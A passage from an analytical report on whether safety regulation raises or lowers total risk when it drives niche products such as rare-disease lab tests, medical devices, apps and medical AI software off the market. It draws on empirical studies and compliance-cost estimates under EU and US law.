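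CLIA still applies, so American laboratories remain under supervision, but there is still a gap in checks on clinical validity. Kahles and colleagues expect that closing it will take a new law. Congress has considered the VALID Act, which would have put commercial and laboratory-developed tests under a single risk-based FDA system, and the VITAL Act, which would have left laboratory-developed tests entirely to CLIA. Neither had become law when Kahles and colleagues published their review in November 2025. The College of American Pathologists favours a role for both the FDA and CLIA, depending on the risk of each test.

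### Obsolete tests and only tests

Losing an obsolete test, like losing an outdated device, may do little harm. If two hospitals each run a test 20 times a year and one stops, patients may even benefit because the other gets more practice. Dombrink and colleagues suggest European networks of reference laboratories to concentrate testing in this way. This works only if samples survive transport and results arrive in time to be useful.

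If the last laboratory offering a test stops, doctors may have nowhere to send the sample. They can sometimes use a broader genetic test or diagnose the disease from its symptoms, with less certainty. Otherwise the patient may go without a diagnosis or any treatment that depends on one.

The equivalence clause applies only where a company sells an equivalent test, so if hospitals and authorities apply it correctly, it does not remove the only test for a condition. In Leuven it would mainly threaten the 12% of in-house tests that were in use before a commercial one appeared, and perhaps some of the 14% that the laboratory preferred on analytical grounds. The 72% with no commercial competitor are at risk from the documentation and from staff retiring without replacements. Cobbaert and colleagues propose a European register of in-house tests for rare diseases, from which a laboratory could at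 least learn that it is about to give up the last test for a disease.

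## Working out whether a withdrawal raises or lowers total risk

A safety law that removes the only test for a rare disease harms some patients, but it may also make hundreds of widely used tests more accurate. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. The arithmetic is simple, but two of the quantities are hard to measure.

### The net risk formula

For a product that stays on the market, the effect of a rule is the number of users times the change in harm per user. For a product that leaves, it is the number of users times the difference between the harm they suffer with a substitute and the harm they suffered with the old product. Some products also harm people who do not use them, and a withdrawal ends that harm. Over one year, the change in total harm is

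ΔR = Σ nᵢ(hᵢ′ − hᵢ) + Σ nⱼ(sⱼ − hⱼ) − E

The first sum covers the products that stay and the second covers those that leave. In both, n is the number of users and h is the harm per user before the rule. After the rule, the harm per user is h′ for a product that stays and s with the substitute for one that leaves. E is the harm to outsiders that the rule ends. A negative ΔR means the rule reduces total harm.

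A lost benefit counts as harm. If a catheter saves 40 of every 1,000 babies who need it, and hospitals have no alternative, the 40 deaths that would occur without it belong in s. Subtracting the 40 lives saved from h as well would count the same babies twice.

s is an average over everyone who used the product, so it can hide large differences between users. Suppose 70% of users switch to another product that injures 2 in every 1,000, the same rate as the old one. The other 30% find no replacement, and 162 in every 1,000 of them come to harm. The average is 50 per 1,000, although the risk to most users has not changed.

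Harm to outsiders matters more for some products than for others. A wrong genetic result can mislead a patient's relatives, and a phone app that copies its user's address book collects data about people who never installed it. If the substitute also harms outsiders, only the difference between the two harms belongs in E.

The second sum can also cover products that never reach the market. In that case n is the number of people who would have used the new product, h is the harm they would have suffered with it, and s is the harm they suffer with whatever they use now.

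### A worked example

Suppose a new rule applies to 100 products (all numbers are invented). Ninety of them each have 10,000 users a year, and meeting the rule cuts their injuries from 2.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 users. The other ten each have 200 users a year and also injure 2.0 per 1,000. Their makers withdraw them because they cannot recover the cost of complying, and the substitutes injure 50 per 1,000.

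The ninety large products have 900,000 users, so the rule prevents 450 injuries a year. The ten small ones have 2,000 users, whose injuries rise from 4 to 100. That adds 96 injuries, so the rule prevents a net 354.

| Policy | Injuries a year, users of the 90 large products | Injuries a year, users of the 10 small products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,800 | 4 | 1,804 |
| Rule for all, and the ten leave | 1,350 | 100 | 1,450 |
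| Rule for the ninety, with the ten exempt | 1,350 | 4 | 1,354 |
| Rule for all, if the ten could afford to comply | 1,350 | 3 | 1,353 |

Exempting the ten products avoids the 96 extra injuries but allows one injury a year that the rule would have prevented if their makers could have afforded to comply. A government that asked only whether the rule does more good than harm would approve it because it leads to 354 fewer injuries, and would miss the improvement from exempting these products.

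If all injuries were equally serious, the substitutes would have to injure more than 227 of every 1,000 users for the rule to raise total harm. But the rule does more harm than good once an average injury among the 2,000 users is about five times as serious as one among the 900,000, as it would be if the 96 injuries were mostly deaths and the 450 were mostly rashes.

The case for the exemption depends on how the substitute compares with the old product. If the substitutes also injured 2 per 1,000, withdrawing the ten products would add no injuries. If some of the ten were much more dangerous than their makers believed, withdrawing all ten could prevent injuries. If a bad product injures 200 per 1,000, its withdrawal averts 30 injuries a year, while withdrawing an ordinary one adds 9.6. Exempting all ten would then cause fewer injuries than withdrawing them all if two were bad, but more if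 three were.

Records of use may not show which products are unsafe. A product with 200 users a year and an injury rate of 2 per 1,000 causes about two injuries in five years, and a count that low is consistent with any true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000. That is precise enough to conclude that the product is safer than a substitute that injures 50 per 1,000, but not one that injures 5.

The dispute is about how dangerous the substitutes are and whether rules remove the worst products or just those with the fewest users. Randomised trials of the fetal surgery balloon directly estimate the harm of going without it, but hardly any other withdrawn niche device has such an estimate. Evidence on both questions comes mostly from larger markets.

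### What patients did when an old gout drug became expensive

Colchicine relieves attacks of gout, a painful inflammation of the joints. American doctors had prescribed it for decades before US law required drug companies to prove that their products worked, and it had never gone through the modern approval process. In 2006 the FDA began the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which encouraged makers of such old drugs to test them and apply for approval.

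One company ran a trial of colchicine, a gout drug, and won approval for its brand, Colcrys. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the FDA also gave Colcrys three years of market exclusivity, and all the generic versions left the market. The average price of a prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011. The generics left because of a regulator's decision, not a commercial withdrawal, and gout is common, so the case is useful mainly as evidence about substitutes.

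*Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years* (2023) covers about 2.7 million patient-years for gout patients with employer insurance between 2007 and 2019. The changes below are adjusted for differences between patients.

| Average per patient | Change in the first year | Change by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Colchicine pills | −16.7% | −27.0% |
| Allopurinol pills, another gout drug | +7.6% | +32.0% |
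| Oral corticosteroid pills | No significant change | +8.3% |
| Emergency department visits for gout | +21.5% | +39.8% |

Every 1,000 patients made roughly 20 extra emergency visits a year at first, and 50 by 2019. Dan Ly, the study's lead author, told UCLA Health that the other medicines "didn't do exactly what colchicine did" and had different side effects.

The first-year figures are better evidence than the later ones. The price jumped once, but emergency visits kept rising for years, which suggests that something else contributed. Medical Xpress (2023) lists limitations that make other causes hard to rule out. The study had no control group, its mix of patients may have changed, and it lacked data on how severe their gout was and how many took over-the-counter painkillers.

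Some patients may have taken fewer pills because their doctors prescribed better. The manufacturer's trial had found that a low dose worked about as well in an attack as the traditional high dose and caused less diarrhoea. Better prescribing would not explain more emergency visits, but it is a benefit of the programme and the calculation should include it. The calculation should also include any harm that the untested versions had caused, which the study did not measure.

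Most patients kept taking colchicine. Another of the researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, thought that insurers, employers and patients had mostly absorbed the higher price. People without insurance, who were not in the data, had nobody to share the cost with and may more often have gone without treatment.

### New drugs after 1962

The best-known attempt to estimate the net effect of a safety law concerns drugs that never reached the market. American law had required evidence of safety since 1938. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that a new drug worked. In a 1973 evaluation of this change, the economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern of drug introductions before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 requirement, and compared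 that with the number that did.

A table from Stanford University reproduces his counts.

| Average number introduced per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

The number of new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single compound that nobody had sold before, fell by about 60% after the law. Peltzman also concluded that the share of ineffective drugs among the new ones had not fallen, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine. If that is right, the law kept out good and bad drugs at about the same rate. The profile reports his estimate of the net cost, $300 to $400 million a year, from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

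Rising costs could produce this result without anyone intending to favour particular drugs. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, published an estimate that developing a drug cost $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. An increase of that size discourages companies from developing drugs with small expected sales, whether or not the drugs work.

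But comparing the years before and after 1962 can't distinguish the law's effects from those of anything else that changed. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. The number of "other new drugs" in the table had already fallen by a third between 1955–1958 and 1959–1962, which hints at other causes. One way to separate these influences is to compare the results with Britain, where the industry worked under different rules.

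Peltzman's test of quality is also open to doubt because it relies heavily on what people bought. Patients often recover without treatment and may credit a useless drug, so sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works. Even Reason, which praised the study's technique, expected the FDA to reject the premise that consumers can judge this.

Rare disasters also make a law's benefits hard to measure. A law that prevents one disaster like thalidomide every thirty years will appear to prevent nothing in most eight-year samples, yet preventing it could outweigh decades of lost benefits. Peltzman considered such disasters and still judged the losses from unsafe and ineffective drugs to be "trivial compared to gains from innovation". His conclusion depends on how often such a disaster would happen without the law, which a single historical case cannot establish.

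His estimate could also be too low. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that an analysis of drug regulation is incomplete if it ignores the unsafe and ineffective treatments, outside the FDA's control, that people use while they wait for an approved one. When people use these treatments, s in the formula is higher than the harm of the untreated disease.

### Recalls of devices approved first in Europe

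For devices, there is better evidence that stricter approval goes with safer products. The EU's old directives were looser, which allows a comparison with the United States. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE marking between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

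Of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) had at least one alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjustment for the type of device, the size of the company and other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). If the EU-first devices had had the same unadjusted rate as the US-first devices, about 33 of them would have had an alert or recall instead of 62.

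The 232 devices include 103 that had no American approval. Some of these may have been too poor to pass, in which case a stricter European rule would have removed the right products. Others may have come from companies that never tried to sell in the United States. The recall figures do not separate these two groups.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A recall may correct a label or follow several deaths, and the number of recalls depends on how hard manufacturers and authorities look for faults. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of earlier research, cites British figures showing that manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, a twelvefold increase that cannot be due only to devices becoming more dangerous.

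Comparing strict and lenient approval within the United States gives the opposite result. Most American devices that need clearance get it because they are similar to one already on sale, while the riskiest go through a much stricter process called premarket approval. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, the strictly reviewed devices had 2.74 times the recall rate of the others. After nine years, the estimated probability of a recall was 32.0% for the strictly reviewed devices and 12.6% for the others. This is probably because the FDA reserves its strictest review for devices that can do the most damage. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for differences of this kind, but could only adjust for those recorded in their data.

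The study did not estimate what European patients gained from earlier access. One of the researchers told TCTMD that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a new device. To the extent that they waited, earlier approval helped patients less than the difference in approval dates suggests.

Evidence requirements may also remove bad products more often than good ones. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* found that, among 903 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States, those without public information about clinical studies were recalled at a higher rate. But a product for a rare condition may lack studies only because few patients have the condition. Neither this study nor the European comparison reports separate results for products with few users, so they give more support to the claim that rules make products safer on average than to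 the claim that the niche products withdrawn from the market are the dangerous ones.

### Apps that left Google's store

The app market has far more products than the device market and better records of which ones disappear. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts the use of personal data and creates compliance work for anyone who handles it. It is meant to protect privacy, not physical safety, but much of its cost to a developer doesn't depend on how many people use the app.

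*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The apps that left around the time GDPR took effect had only about 3.3% of total usage, which is consistent with fixed costs driving out the smallest products.

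The apps that left were also more intrusive than average. Of the apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% left within one quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that asked for none. About half of all apps asked for such a permission, so roughly a third of those that left had asked for none. If the GDPR caused these exits, it removed small apps in general and intrusive ones more often.

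A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes whether the GDPR caused the drop in apps on Google's store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop.

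The pattern of exits cannot show whether the withdrawals raised or lowered total risk. Janßen and colleagues point out that the apps that left had received few updates. Their developers may have seen no point in paying for compliance, or the apps may have been removed because they were outdated. Google had separately threatened to remove apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so its enforcement could explain why intrusive apps left more often. Janßen and colleagues place that enforcement well before the GDPR, while the Oxford response argues that Google carried it out in 2018.

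Some direct evidence suggests that the law mattered. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The number of new apps also fell by about half on both Google's and Apple's stores, which removals by Google alone would not explain. But there was no unaffected group for comparison. Among apps from the EU, 42.1% left in the year after the law took effect, compared with between 37.7% and 50% in each of six distant countries, so either the law affected developers worldwide or something else did.

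Users probably lost more from the new apps that were never launched than from the old ones that left. Launches fell by 47.2%, and the total usage of apps launched after the law, relative to the size of the market, was 45.3% lower than that of earlier groups at the same age. Since usage fell almost as much as the number of apps, the missing apps would have been nearly as popular as those that launched. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so higher costs kept out future successes as well as failures.

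Janßen and colleagues estimated that each user would eventually lose benefits worth 28.74 dollars a year and gain back between 1.13 and 11.25 dollars in privacy from less intrusive apps. They had little confidence in the dollar value of the loss. If developers can partly predict which apps will succeed, the model gives a loss of 17.5% of users' benefits instead of 32%, or about 15.75 dollars. The highest privacy estimate would then offset most of the loss, before counting any benefit to people in other users' address books.

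Usage is a reasonable measure of an app's value but a bad measure of a medical device's. Losing 3.3% of app usage may inconvenience few people, but a catheter used on a tiny fraction of patients can be the best treatment for a newborn with a particular heart defect. The study is good evidence of which products fixed costs may remove from the market, but much weaker evidence of how much harm this does.

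### The dispute over counting side effects

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the standard framework for the general problem in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. They called the danger a rule is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger the rule creates a countervailing risk. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares regulators with doctors, whose treatments nearly always have side effects. A doctor should neither ignore side effects nor refuse every treatment that has them. The aim is to maximize the target risk removed minus the countervailing risk added.

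In one of Wiener's examples, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 people and killed 32 children by 1997. Airbags saved more people than they killed, but moving children to the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the occupant could protect both groups. Graham and Wiener called such an option "risk-superior". Exempting the ten small products in the worked example is close to risk-superior, because it removes nearly all the added harm and keeps nearly all the benefit.

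They also explained why regulators overlook countervailing risks. Agencies have narrow duties, so the officials who certify a device may not be responsible for patients who can no longer get it. People who take no part in drafting a rule are easy to forget, and organised groups may shift risks onto them.

Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that this method includes only harmful side effects, so its results always count against regulation. Rules can also have accidental benefits. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, intended to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. A device law could have similar effects. A manufacturer that improves an implant for Europe may sell the better version everywhere, and an inspector may find a fault that nobody was looking for. The worked example includes no benefits of this kind, so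 its figure of 354 could be too low.

Graham and Wiener had considered accidental benefits but expected them to be rarer, since organised groups have a motive to push risks onto others and nobody has a similar motive to create benefits for others. Rascoff and Revesz replied that this reasoning covers only two of the four types of risk that Graham and Wiener distinguished, those in which risk moves from one group of people to another. Withdrawals of niche products do move risk in this way, from the many users of ordinary products to the few users of the withdrawn ones. But here the people who bear the added risk have had organised support. Manufacturers and specialist doctors have lobbied the EU on behalf of children with heart defects, while the people whom a safer implant spares from injury never find out and so have no reason to lobby.

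The same imbalance affects estimates of cost. Companies can document what they pay a notified body, but nobody can list the patients who would have received a defective hip implant without the rule. Companies may also overestimate their costs because they have not yet found cheaper ways to comply, while cost surveys can underestimate them by missing companies that gave up early. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, accepts that advance estimates can be wrong and recommends reviewing rules once their effects are known.

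Some economists also treat compliance spending as a health risk, because it leaves people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Graham and Wiener excluded this effect from their method because any kind of spending has it. Rascoff and Revesz report that many analyses that include it assume one death for every 14.7 million dollars spent, in 1999 prices. If each of the 100 products in the example cost 50,000 dollars a year to certify, the total of 5 million dollars would correspond to about a third of a death a year. On these figures, compliance costs do far more harm by driving products off the market than by making people poorer.

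Plausible countervailing risks sometimes prove to be small. In the 1990s, opponents of stricter American limits on ground-level ozone argued that the ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, so cleaner air would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. A federal court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider this. In 2001 the agency concluded that the added harm was negligible compared with the health benefits of the stricter limits, although some economists thought the agency had given the evidence of harm too little weight.

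The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiener wrote in 1998 that regulation over the previous three decades had almost certainly helped more than it had hurt, and in 2020 that a full analysis must include accidental benefits as well as harms. He also suggested choosing which effects to investigate by asking whether better information could change the decision and how much it would cost to get.

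In the worked example, the decision about the ten small products depends mainly on whether the substitutes are more dangerous than the products they replace. If they are, exempting the ten products is right whether the rule averts 450 injuries elsewhere or 300. The difference in danger is also easier to measure than the main benefit. By the sample-size formula for trials, roughly 170 users in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 2 and 50 injuries per 1,000, while confirming a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 would take about 110,000 in each.

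## Which AI systems would be withdrawn under stricter safety requirements

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no withdrawals to count yet. A forecast of which AI systems would be withdrawn has to start from how compliance costs arise. The closest precedent is medical software, where the MDR tightened the rules.

### Costs per firm, system, version and use

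| What determines the cost | Examples | Products most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Quality management system, regulatory staff | Those whose maker sells little else |
| Number of systems | Risk analysis, technical documentation, conformity assessment, clinical study | Those with few users |
| Number of model versions | Repeated safety tests, new assessment after a major change | Those with few users and frequent updates |
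| Number of uses | Human review of results, storage of logs | Those that earn little per use, however many users they have |

A safety cost that arises with each use doesn't threaten a niche product more than a widely used one. Suppose a rule requires a doctor to check every result, and each check takes five euros' worth of time. Checking would cost 1,000 euros a year for a tool that produces 200 results and a million for one that produces 200,000, but five euros per result for both. Such a rule can make a cheap tool not worth using, however many users it has.

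Compliance costs for each system or version threaten niche products directly, because the maker must sell more to break even. Firm-wide costs threaten them mainly when the maker has few other products to spread those costs across. *A Business Model Framework for Software as a Medical Device Startups* lists the main regulatory costs for new medical software firms as staff, the quality system, notified body fees and clinical studies. None of these depends much on how many hospitals buy the software.

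### What the AI Act may cost

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had studied the costs for the European Commission. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* puts a new quality management system at 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus 71,400 euros a year for maintenance, or 550,000 to 687,000 euros over five years.

Suppose a diagnostic tool earns a margin of 5,000 euros a year from each hospital that uses it. If the tool is the firm's only product, the firm needs 22 to 28 hospitals just to pay for its quality system. If ten such tools share the system, each needs about three hospitals.

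CEPS stressed that firms with a quality system in place do not pay for it again. This applies to most medical AI, because the MDR already requires such a system, and Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to build the AI Act's requirements into it. Firms that are new to regulated products are more likely to bear the full cost. One example would be a small company whose software marks exams in a minority language, since the Act classifies the assessment of students as high-risk. Most stand-alone systems of this kind avoid the fees of an outside assessor.

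CEPS published its figures to rebut the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller had also estimated that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to 400,000 euros. According to CEPS, the 31 billion euros came from applying a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, although only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone would reduce the total to about 3 billion euros. CEPS added that only firms that did not already meet any of the requirements would face the full 17%.

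Mueller's figure for a single firm is more plausible. CEPS suspected that he had added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance, which a firm without a quality system could well have to pay in its first year. Its five-year total would be higher. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the official estimates were much lower because Commission staff had left out the quality system. The staff said that most companies making AI already had one, so including it would be "misleading". That may be true of the average company, but a niche product is often the only product of a very small company, which may not have a quality system.

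The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) states that "no reliable calculations" exist because most of the Act did not yet apply. It instead uses the 2021 cost estimates of about 10,000 euros for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification in some cases.

The Commission also estimates that costs would be 34% higher without agreed technical standards, based on a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early. It appears to have counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, the same calculation gives about 57%. The survey received only 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees.

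At the other extreme, *Making digital regulation work* reports that applying the standards would cost small and medium-sized firms at least about 200,000 euros a year. The figure comes from a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 AI providers. The study covered about 35 planned standards, each of which could take 6 to 12 months to implement. Companies that hope for lighter rules have no reason to underestimate the cost. The standards are also voluntary, although a firm that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance another way.

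Costs under the MDR provide a check on these forecasts. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* cites about 80,000 euros for the initial certification of a quality system and 25,000 a year afterwards. The table shows how many hospitals, each paying 5,000 euros a year, would be needed to cover each estimate.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost over five years (euros) | Hospitals needed |
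|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One high-risk system, from a company with good existing practice | At most 87,500, even if the cost recurred every year | At most 4 |
| *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* | Certifying and keeping a quality system under the MDR | 205,000 | 9 |
| CEPS | Building and maintaining a new quality system | 550,000–687,000 | 22–28 |
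| *Making digital regulation work* | Applying the AI Act's technical standards in a smaller firm | From about 1 million | 40 or more |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten or more largely because they describe different firms. If the Commission's estimate is roughly right, an established manufacturer could keep a tool that only five hospitals use, but a newcomer with the same tool would fail under any of the other estimates. The AI Act therefore seems likely to remove small firms' only products before large firms' minor ones.

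### Medical software that moved up a class

Under the old directives, much medical software was in class I, so manufacturers certified it themselves. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy for medical software firms, recalls that even some radiology AI was in this class.

Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now at least class IIa, and a notified body must assess it. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

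*Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* surveyed 35 firms. Of the 31 that had sold software under the directives, about half had to move a product up from class I. The survey found no statistically significant difference in reported burden between these reclassifying firms and the others, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate difference, and only about 5% of the firms invited had replied. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute the whole burden to Rule 11, since the MDR also raised costs for software that stayed in its class.

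OpenRegulatory describes two withdrawals that resulted from the rule but does not name the companies. The first company was a family business with about five employees and a yearly profit of 30,000 to 80,000 euros. Certification would have cost it 30,000 to 80,000 euros. The chief executive had done most of the regulatory work and would probably have needed a part-time employee to help.

OpenRegulatory estimates the extra cost at 80,000 euros or more a year, including 50,000 for the audit. This counts the full audit every year, although a certificate can last five years. If the firm paid 50,000 euros once every five years and a smaller amount for checks in between, the extra cost would be a little over 40,000 euros a year. That would still turn a bad year's profit into a loss, but it would leave some profit in a good year. The decision was closer than OpenRegulatory suggests, and a slightly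 larger firm might have gone ahead.

The company wrote a separate statement of purpose for each feature, removed only the features with a medical purpose, and still sells the rest of the software. The authority's inspectors accepted this approach.

The second product was an app that a doctor and a few partners had built from the doctor's research. It predicted a health problem from information that users entered, and a small group of patients relied on it. The team worked in its spare time and the app earned nothing. Certification would have cost up to 80,000 euros, so they took it off the market. The app could not have broken even with any number of users, because new users brought in no revenue.

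According to OpenRegulatory, neither product had received a complaint of real harm. This is weak evidence that they were safe, because a patient who receives a wrong prediction may never connect it with what happened later, and an app with few users would generate few complaints anyway. OpenRegulatory is openly hostile to the MDR but admits it does not know whether the stricter rules will improve safety.

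Many AI products would probably lose features in the same way as the family firm's software. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) works through the design of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. If the chatbot gives only general information about strokes, it will probably stay outside device law. If it tailors its answers to the patient's condition, it may be giving medical advice, which would make it a medical device. A developer who can't afford certification has a reason to remove the personal advice, which may be what the patient most needs.

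Consumer products are especially likely to be withdrawn. Only 8 of the 35 software firms thought certification worthwhile for a product sold to individuals, compared with 21 to 24 for products sold to professionals, institutions or insurers. People choosing an app seldom look for the certificate that hospitals often require.

### How the AI Act adds to device law

Soon, medical software that uses AI will also become a high-risk system under the AI Act when it moves from class I to class IIa.

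The developer should not need two separate procedures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act check is part of the device assessment, and that one notified body may do both if it is designated under both laws. Such bodies may be scarce at first. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities the system depends on, and the Commission warned that the delay could hold up products or force companies to find an assessor in another country.

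Under the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, AI features that only assist users or improve efficiency no longer make a device high-risk, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission can also waive AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, but it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The requirements apply to medical devices from August 2028. If a review takes 18 months, a developer who wants a certificate by then has to apply around February 2027, possibly without knowing which requirements will remain. A large company can prepare for all of them, but a small one may prefer to wait and launch late.

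The EU may also change Rule 11. The Commission's 2025 reform proposal would put medical software in class I unless specific conditions apply. Al-Faruque (2026), *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that the aim is to avoid moving software into a higher class when it has little effect on patients.

Freyer and colleagues doubt that the draft would achieve this. Software that informs treatment in a serious situation would still be in class IIa, as would some software for non-serious situations, which leaves little for class I. If they are right, neither of the products that OpenRegulatory describes would be certain to be exempt.

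### Updates and old versions

The AI Act is less strict than the MDR towards products already on sale. Under Article 111, a high-risk system on the market when the duties begin does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The MDR had no lasting exemption of this kind. Under the AI Act, a tool with few users could stay on sale for years before a major update required its developer to pay for compliance.

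AI systems need updates far more often than catheters do. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes that can require a new assessment of a high-risk system if they affect compliance, including new training data, upgraded software libraries, and corrections for newly discovered kinds of failure. Fixing a safety fault can therefore cost a developer more than leaving it alone, because the fix may require a new assessment.

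If each new assessment costs 20,000 euros and the developer needs two a year, the assessments add 40,000 euros to its annual costs. At 5,000 euros a year per hospital, the developer would need eight more hospitals to cover them. A developer with 15 hospitals earns 75,000 euros a year and would spend more than half of it on these assessments.

The developer can save this money by not updating the model. According to Freyer and colleagues, manufacturers of medical AI often freeze the model once it is on the market. The product then remains available and would not be counted as withdrawn, but its accuracy may decline as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

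The AI Act lets developers get certain changes approved in advance, and the reform proposal would add the same option to the MDR. This helps with planned retraining on new data, but not with unexpected faults or changes of supplier.

### Cheaper development and cheaper paperwork

AI tools have made software cheaper to write, so certification now makes up a larger share of a product's total cost. In an invented example, a specialised diagnostic tool once cost 500,000 euros to develop and now costs 50,000, while certification still costs 250,000 over five years. If each hospital pays 25,000 euros over the same period, the number of hospitals needed to cover these costs falls from 30 to 12.

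| | Without certification | With certification |
|---|---|---|
| Development costs 500,000 euros | 20 | 30 |
| Development costs 50,000 euros | 2 | 12 |

Cheaper development makes more niche tools viable even with certification, but certification now raises the threshold for viability sixfold, whereas it used to raise it by half. A specialist clinic could cheaply build a tool for itself and two or three other clinics, but the rule would prevent it from selling the tool. More of the losses would therefore be products that never reach the market, as with apps after the GDPR.

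AI may also reduce the cost of certification. In MedTech Europe's 2024 survey, nearly three quarters of manufacturers' regulatory costs were staff pay. If AI halved staff time, the total would fall by a little over a third. The family firm might not have needed its part-time employee, but it would still have had to pay the notified body. These savings would not have saved the academic app, because the fee alone was too much for a product with no income.

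Small firms without legal expertise can already use programs to work out what the EU AI Act requires of them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines these programs. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models judge whether a system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

Such tools can save only so much, because a language model can describe a clinical study but can't supply the patients. If anyone can produce a convincing document in an hour, the document is also weaker evidence that the developer was careful, so notified bodies may ask for more tests. That would cancel part of the saving and leave developers of niche products with the costs they can least afford.

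### Tasks that need no separate product

Many niche tasks no longer need specialised software. A doctor can ask a general-purpose model to summarise research on a rare disease, and a charity can use the same model to translate advice into a language with few speakers. No firm has to certify these uses as separate products, so there is no niche product to withdraw.

Under device law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. Marsfeldt and colleagues compare two identical wooden sticks, one sold for ice lollies and the other for holding down a patient's tongue. Only the second is a medical device. Similarly, a general chatbot stays outside the MDR even if thousands of people ask it about their symptoms, while a chatbot sold for one rare disease needs a certificate. The rules are therefore hardest on developers who have tested a product for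 a particular group of patients and want to say so.

Existing law has not been strictly enforced. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots in September 2024. None had regulatory approval in Europe, the United States or Australia, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts, with names such as "Doctor" or "Therapist". Many of these products cost almost nothing to make, so their makers would probably withdraw them if an authority demanded certificates. Strictly enforcing existing law could therefore remove a larger number of niche AI products than a new law would.

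### When the underlying model changes

A specialised product can also disappear because of a decision about the general-purpose model it runs on. The model's developer may delay it, retire it, or block certain requests. The small firm that built the product may then be unable to sell it, even if the firm met every requirement.

Both leading American developers held back models in 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

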